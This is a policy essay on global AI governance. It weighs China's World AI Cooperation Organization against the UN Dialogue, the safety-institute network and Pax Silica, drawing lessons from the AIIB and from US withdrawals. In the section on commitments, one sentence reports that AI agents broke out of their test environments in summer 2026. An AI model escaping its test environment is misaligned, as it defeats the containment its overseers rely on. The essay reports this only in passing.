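Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) credits Chinese companies more than Chinese diplomats, arguing that Beijing's overtures would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use. The timing only partly fits this argument. China's UN resolution on capacity-building won broad support in July 2024, months before DeepSeek-V3 drew worldwide attention to Chinese models. Governments were evidently willing to support capacity-building in principle without good Chinese models, though they may need such models before they build public services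 on Chinese technology.

In July 2026, Xi Jinping warned about loss of control over AI. In the account by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo recalls a leading safety researcher joking that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". The warning could have moved other texts in the opposite direction on safety, but the statement that APEC ministers issued in Chengdu later that month did not reflect it.

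### Seats and influence

Before WAICO and the UN Dialogue, few governments were much involved in AI diplomacy. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that only a few states took an active and continuous part in the most significant international work. WAICO now has 38 founding members, most of them developing countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua, credits WAICO with strengthening the Global South's representation and voice.

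Countries such as Laos and Togo are now better represented in AI governance, but nobody can yet show that they have more influence. Showing this would require a case in which one of them altered a decision, and WAICO has not announced any decisions. If the Council takes up Kazakh President Tokayev's request for common testing standards, a member other than China will have changed the agenda.

The UN brought more countries into AI governance than WAICO did, and did so earlier. Several of the experts convened by Tanner and colleagues saw the UN's Geneva Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance. China supported the Dialogue but did not lead the negotiations that created it. Most of the increase in participation would probably have happened without WAICO.

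Commentators on both sides have been somewhat careless in describing who joined WAICO. Speakers in the same expert discussion dismissed it partly because they said it had few African participants, but ten of the first 29 signatories were African states. Chatham House describes all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, which stretches the term to include Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

China attends the large political meetings on AI but is still outside the network of AI safety institutes, so its access has improved less than its attendance suggests. Past cases give some reason to expect that network to widen. In *Back to Basics*, Daugirdas and Linos follow several small, informal clubs that Western governments set up to avoid slow international organizations, and find that many later admitted the countries they had left out. The G7 launched one of them, the Financial Action Task Force,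 in 1989 to fight money laundering. Russia was on its blacklist in 2002 and became a full member in 2003. In 2005 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, urged every state to follow the group's recommendations. Today 205 jurisdictions take part in some form.

The safety institutes may come to need China in the same way, because people everywhere run Chinese open-weight models, and a testing method that Chinese developers ignore will not cover many of those models. But countries that defied the money-laundering group also risked losing access to American financial markets, while the institutes have little to threaten anyone with.

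### Commitments

China has ratified one AI treaty, WAICO's founding agreement, and published accounts of it describe no safety duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had suggested that an early test of Beijing's intentions would be whether the July 2025 conference in Shanghai led to concrete commitments on frontier safety. A non-binding action plan and a longer version of a voluntary company pledge followed.

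The incident channel that China and the United States agreed to in September 2026 is more substantial, and it could not exist without China. But Beijing shares the credit with Washington, and alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped bring about the agreement. Chinese developers also began to publish more about safety that autumn. Years of contact with foreign specialists may have encouraged them, but so may incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

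Forums without China have not done much better than those that include it. The ministers in Seoul never finished their plan for risk thresholds, which China had not joined, and the EU has postponed part of its AI Act. China's presence therefore does not explain why international commitments remain weak. Since 2025, American opposition explains more of the weakness, because Washington rejects binding global rules outright. China says it wants a global framework but has not proposed a rule that would restrict its own companies, and its position has never been tested in a negotiation where the United States supported such a framework.

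### Overlapping bodies and the choice among them

Political scientists call a crowded field like this one a regime complex. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, define it as a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. The lack of hierarchy matters most, because it leaves no agreed way to decide whose rules prevail, and governments can reopen in one forum what they settled in another. Georgia, for example, has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. If the two ever made conflicting demands, Georgia would have to decide for itself which to follow.

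Governments exploit this in several ways. In forum shopping, a state takes an issue to whichever existing body is most likely to give the answer it wants. In regime shifting, it moves negotiations or standards-writing from one body to another to change the outcome. States unhappy with existing institutions may also threaten to leave them or build new ones, which scholars call contested multilateralism.

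The United States and China both choose forums that suit their interests on each issue. The United States takes supply chains to Pax Silica and frontier AI incidents to a bilateral channel, and avoids the General Assembly, where it loses votes. China prefers the General Assembly for development, sent working papers on autonomous weapons to a treaty body where it can block a decision, and discusses frontier AI incidents with Washington. It went beyond choosing among existing forums when it founded WAICO. Alter and Raustiala offer an explanation that fits China well, which is that older organizations preserve the balance of power from the time of their founding, so a rising power may find it easier to start a new one than to reform them.

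The theory needs some adjusting for AI, where there were few established institutions to resent. The General Assembly created the UN Dialogue a month after Li Qiang proposed WAICO, so disappointment with the Dialogue cannot have been his motive. China's grievance was more plausibly with the G7 and the network of safety institutes, which never let it in.

China is far from the only government creating new bodies. Pax Silica began in December 2025. In July 2026, the head of the ITU, Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include leaders from Kazakhstan, Singapore and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic.

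Alter and Raustiala find benefits in having many overlapping bodies. The bodies can experiment, and competition among them can bring in money and ideas. But only rich states can afford to send experts to every meeting, and some problems may fall outside every body's mandate. More bodies could thus weaken the governments that WAICO is supposed to help.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

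China has built a rival institution before. In October 2013 Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), and the Obama administration lobbied its allies to stay out, warning that a Chinese-led bank would weaken environmental and social standards. But according to USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Britain announced on March 12, 2015, that it would join, and France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland followed within days. The bank began with 57 founding members and now has 110.

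| | AIIB | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | October 2013 | July 2025 |
| Founding members | 57 | 38 |
| G7 countries that joined early | Britain, France, Germany and Italy | None |
| Voting | China reduced its share but kept a veto | The agreement sets a procedure; public accounts do not describe it |
| What members get | Loans for infrastructure | Training, shared projects and help finding suppliers |

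China made concessions to achieve that result. According to IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, Chinese negotiators cut their own voting share, promised to follow international standards and hired veterans of older development banks to write the new bank's policies. China has not publicized any similar concessions over WAICO. The two organizations also offer different benefits. Germany's finance ministry could see the potential value of a share in a development bank, but a training center in Shanghai has little to teach a country with its own AI laboratories. Relations between Europe and China were also warmer in 2015.

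WAICO's lack of Western members does not yet show that none will join. In early December 2026 the proposal was a little over sixteen months old, and Britain joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank seventeen months after Xi proposed it. Many Western countries could still join late, but there is no sign that they will. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, considers China's offer more attractive than its earlier attempts at technology governance bodies, which were not particularly successful. She wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes it is gaining support.

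The AIIB also shows how a new body can affect an old one without opposing it. American University (2025) describes the bank as a supporter of the existing multilateral system, and its founding purpose includes working closely with other development banks. But Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2022), in *Supporting Information for The Impact of China’s AIIB on the World Bank*, estimate that the AIIB's founding members had fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects after the AIIB opened. They ran a placebo test to check that the result did not simply reflect which kinds of countries joined. Their evidence suggests that the founders drove the decline, rather than the World Bank punishing them.

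Borrowers with a second lender may simply have used it, and it isn't clear that this hurt anyone but the World Bank. The equivalent for AI would be WAICO members sending fewer officials to UN training programs or requesting less from the UN's planned fund. China offers too little training to reduce demand for either by much soon.

### What happens when a major power steps back

WAICO's founding coincided with an American retreat that also affects the older forums. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) draws on 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. Withdrawals seldom end an organization, though the exit of a founding member raises the risk. About half of the states that leave come back. When a powerful state leaves, others may follow. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries had left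 by 2017.

Their research also suggests that agreement may become easier after a state leaves, because the state that leaves usually disagrees with most of the other members. They suggest that governments might not have agreed on the recent pandemic treaty if the United States had still been negotiating in the World Health Organization.

The parallel is loose, since the UN Dialogue has no membership to give up and the United States still belongs to the UN, but both mechanisms are worth checking. Few countries have followed the United States. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against the scientific panel, and Britain had its own reasons for refusing to sign in Paris.

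The summits offer mixed evidence on whether agreement became easier. The Paris statement, which the United States did not sign, kept language on rights and the UN that the New Delhi declaration lacks, but no one took the opportunity to write tougher safety rules.

### A forecast from July 2025

In July 2025 Paul Triolo predicted in WIRED that a coalition of China, Singapore, Britain and the EU would lead work on safeguards for frontier AI. This was reasonable at the time, since Washington favored rapid AI development while Singapore and Shanghai were hosting discussions of safety.

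The forecast has only partly come true. All four have worked on the problem, and delegates from Britain and Singapore attended a closed-door discussion of frontier safety at the 2026 conference in Shanghai. Britain's institute has also tested a Chinese model. But the four have announced no joint program, and the other three do their shared technical work in a network without China and have joined Pax Silica. The four may be cooperating confidentially, but a coalition that led in secret would not match the one Triolo described.

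The forecast was most wrong about the United States, which it left out. China's first intergovernmental agreement on frontier AI incidents is with Washington. American researchers also kept up contacts below the government level. China Focus reports that members of the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI.

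Triolo's view had shifted by the summer of 2026. He described China as building a parallel system of testers that differed in independence and legal powers from those in Britain, Singapore, Japan and the United States, and he looked to the upcoming talks between the United States and China to begin joint work. Britain's plan for a G20 compact in 2027 could still bring together a version of the original coalition, including the United States.

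### Two blocs or a division of labor

Guey and colleagues believe that AI governance is acquiring a second pole, which would center on WAICO. By their coding, no existing organization is open to every state, applies no test of political values, and builds its agenda around development. Several experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would make people see governance as a contest between two camps. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the rights group ARTICLE 19 sees a strategy of building parallel institutions. In his view, officials from member states learn China's approach, which defers to state control of information, and then promote it in more influential forums.

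The opposing claim is that the bodies complement one another. The WAICO agreement commits the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO's training plans also resemble the global fund that António Guterres has proposed. In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová calls WAICO mostly a container for work that China already does with individual countries. If she is right, WAICO has mostly renamed existing ties and has done little to divide global AI governance.

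Alvin Wang Graylin thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intent and the complementary reading is right about WAICO's substance. That seems fair for now, though substance can follow intent once an organization has staff and money. Guey and colleagues favor a third possibility, "a caucus with an address", in which developing countries agree on a position in Shanghai and then carry it to the UN. Such a caucus would strengthen China's position while leaving the UN at the center, and the evidence for it would be a record of WAICO members speaking and voting alike.

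AI governance would truly split into two blocs only if their rules conflicted or governments had to choose between them. WAICO has almost no rules, and Kazakhstan, Kenya and Georgia each belong to bodies on both sides. American pressure on Kazakhstan is the closest case so far to a forced choice. AI governance is dividing more clearly by subject, with development discussed at the UN and in Shanghai, supply chains in Pax Silica, and frontier testing in a few capitals. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes the result as the work of many actors with different kinds of power and no common plans.

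Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warned in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and advised watching whether scattered institutions learn to organize themselves. They most need to do so on testing, because Chinese institutes and the Western network are developing methods separately. A model could pass in Shanghai and fail in London, and nobody could say which result to trust. Graylin heard unprompted support in Shanghai for an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the UN's nuclear agency. As a smaller first step, either side could run the other's tests on the same model.

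### Whether the United States should return

In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make the commercial case for going back. They concede that China's engagement may have been more performance than substance, but expect it to benefit China through technical standards and exports. Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organizations in 2025. Since 2017, Chinese state and private firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries, and governments may copy the rules that suit the equipment.

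A Chinese standard on training data requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source and reject the source if more than 5%, or 200 items, contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that includes politically unwelcome material. If other countries adopted such a rule, an American company would have to build a separate model for them, censor its product or leave the market, while Chinese models would already comply.

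This worry is serious but still hypothetical. Wong and Fedasiuk name no country outside China that has adopted the training-data rule, and their closest examples are announcements of joint standards with Laos and Cambodia. They also acknowledge debate over whether China's many proposals to standards bodies reflect skill or sheer volume.

A safety argument for the United States to return is stronger in some ways, because an agreement without it leaves out most frontier development. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. The United States could return without joining WAICO. Graylin suggests observer status there, along with technical work on evaluation standards, as an easy way to avoid leaving capacity-building entirely to China.

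The case for the United States staying out of these forums starts with how little they have done. None has bound an American company to anything, and the EU's AI Act, which does bind American companies, applies whether or not American diplomats attend a summit. American executives sit on the ITU's new commission and had lunch with the G7's leaders. Washington also kept its direct channel to Beijing, which produced the most concrete agreement. Caster, a critic of WAICO, judges China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" at present, though he warns against dismissing it.

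Threatening to leave an international body can even help a country bargain. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, then dropped the threat after winning lower costs for the United States. Countries that leave can also usually rejoin. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, twice and rejoined both times. It rejoined the second time partly to keep China from gaining influence over global standards in its absence. It is due to leave again on December 31, 2026.

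On present evidence, the United States has lost little by staying away. Losses are more likely to come later and would be harder to reverse, because technical standards can last for decades, far longer than the effects of missing a summit. This is a reason to put sending engineers to standards bodies and testers to the UN's technical meetings well ahead of who signs the next declaration. There is also a case for consistency, since Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honor an agreement, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawals damage a country's reputation as a reliable partner.

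Wong and Fedasiuk end with the more basic difficulty that Americans have not agreed among themselves on what they want other countries to do about AI. A delegation from Washington could easily attend the UN Dialogue in New York in May 2027, but it would need to know what to ask for.
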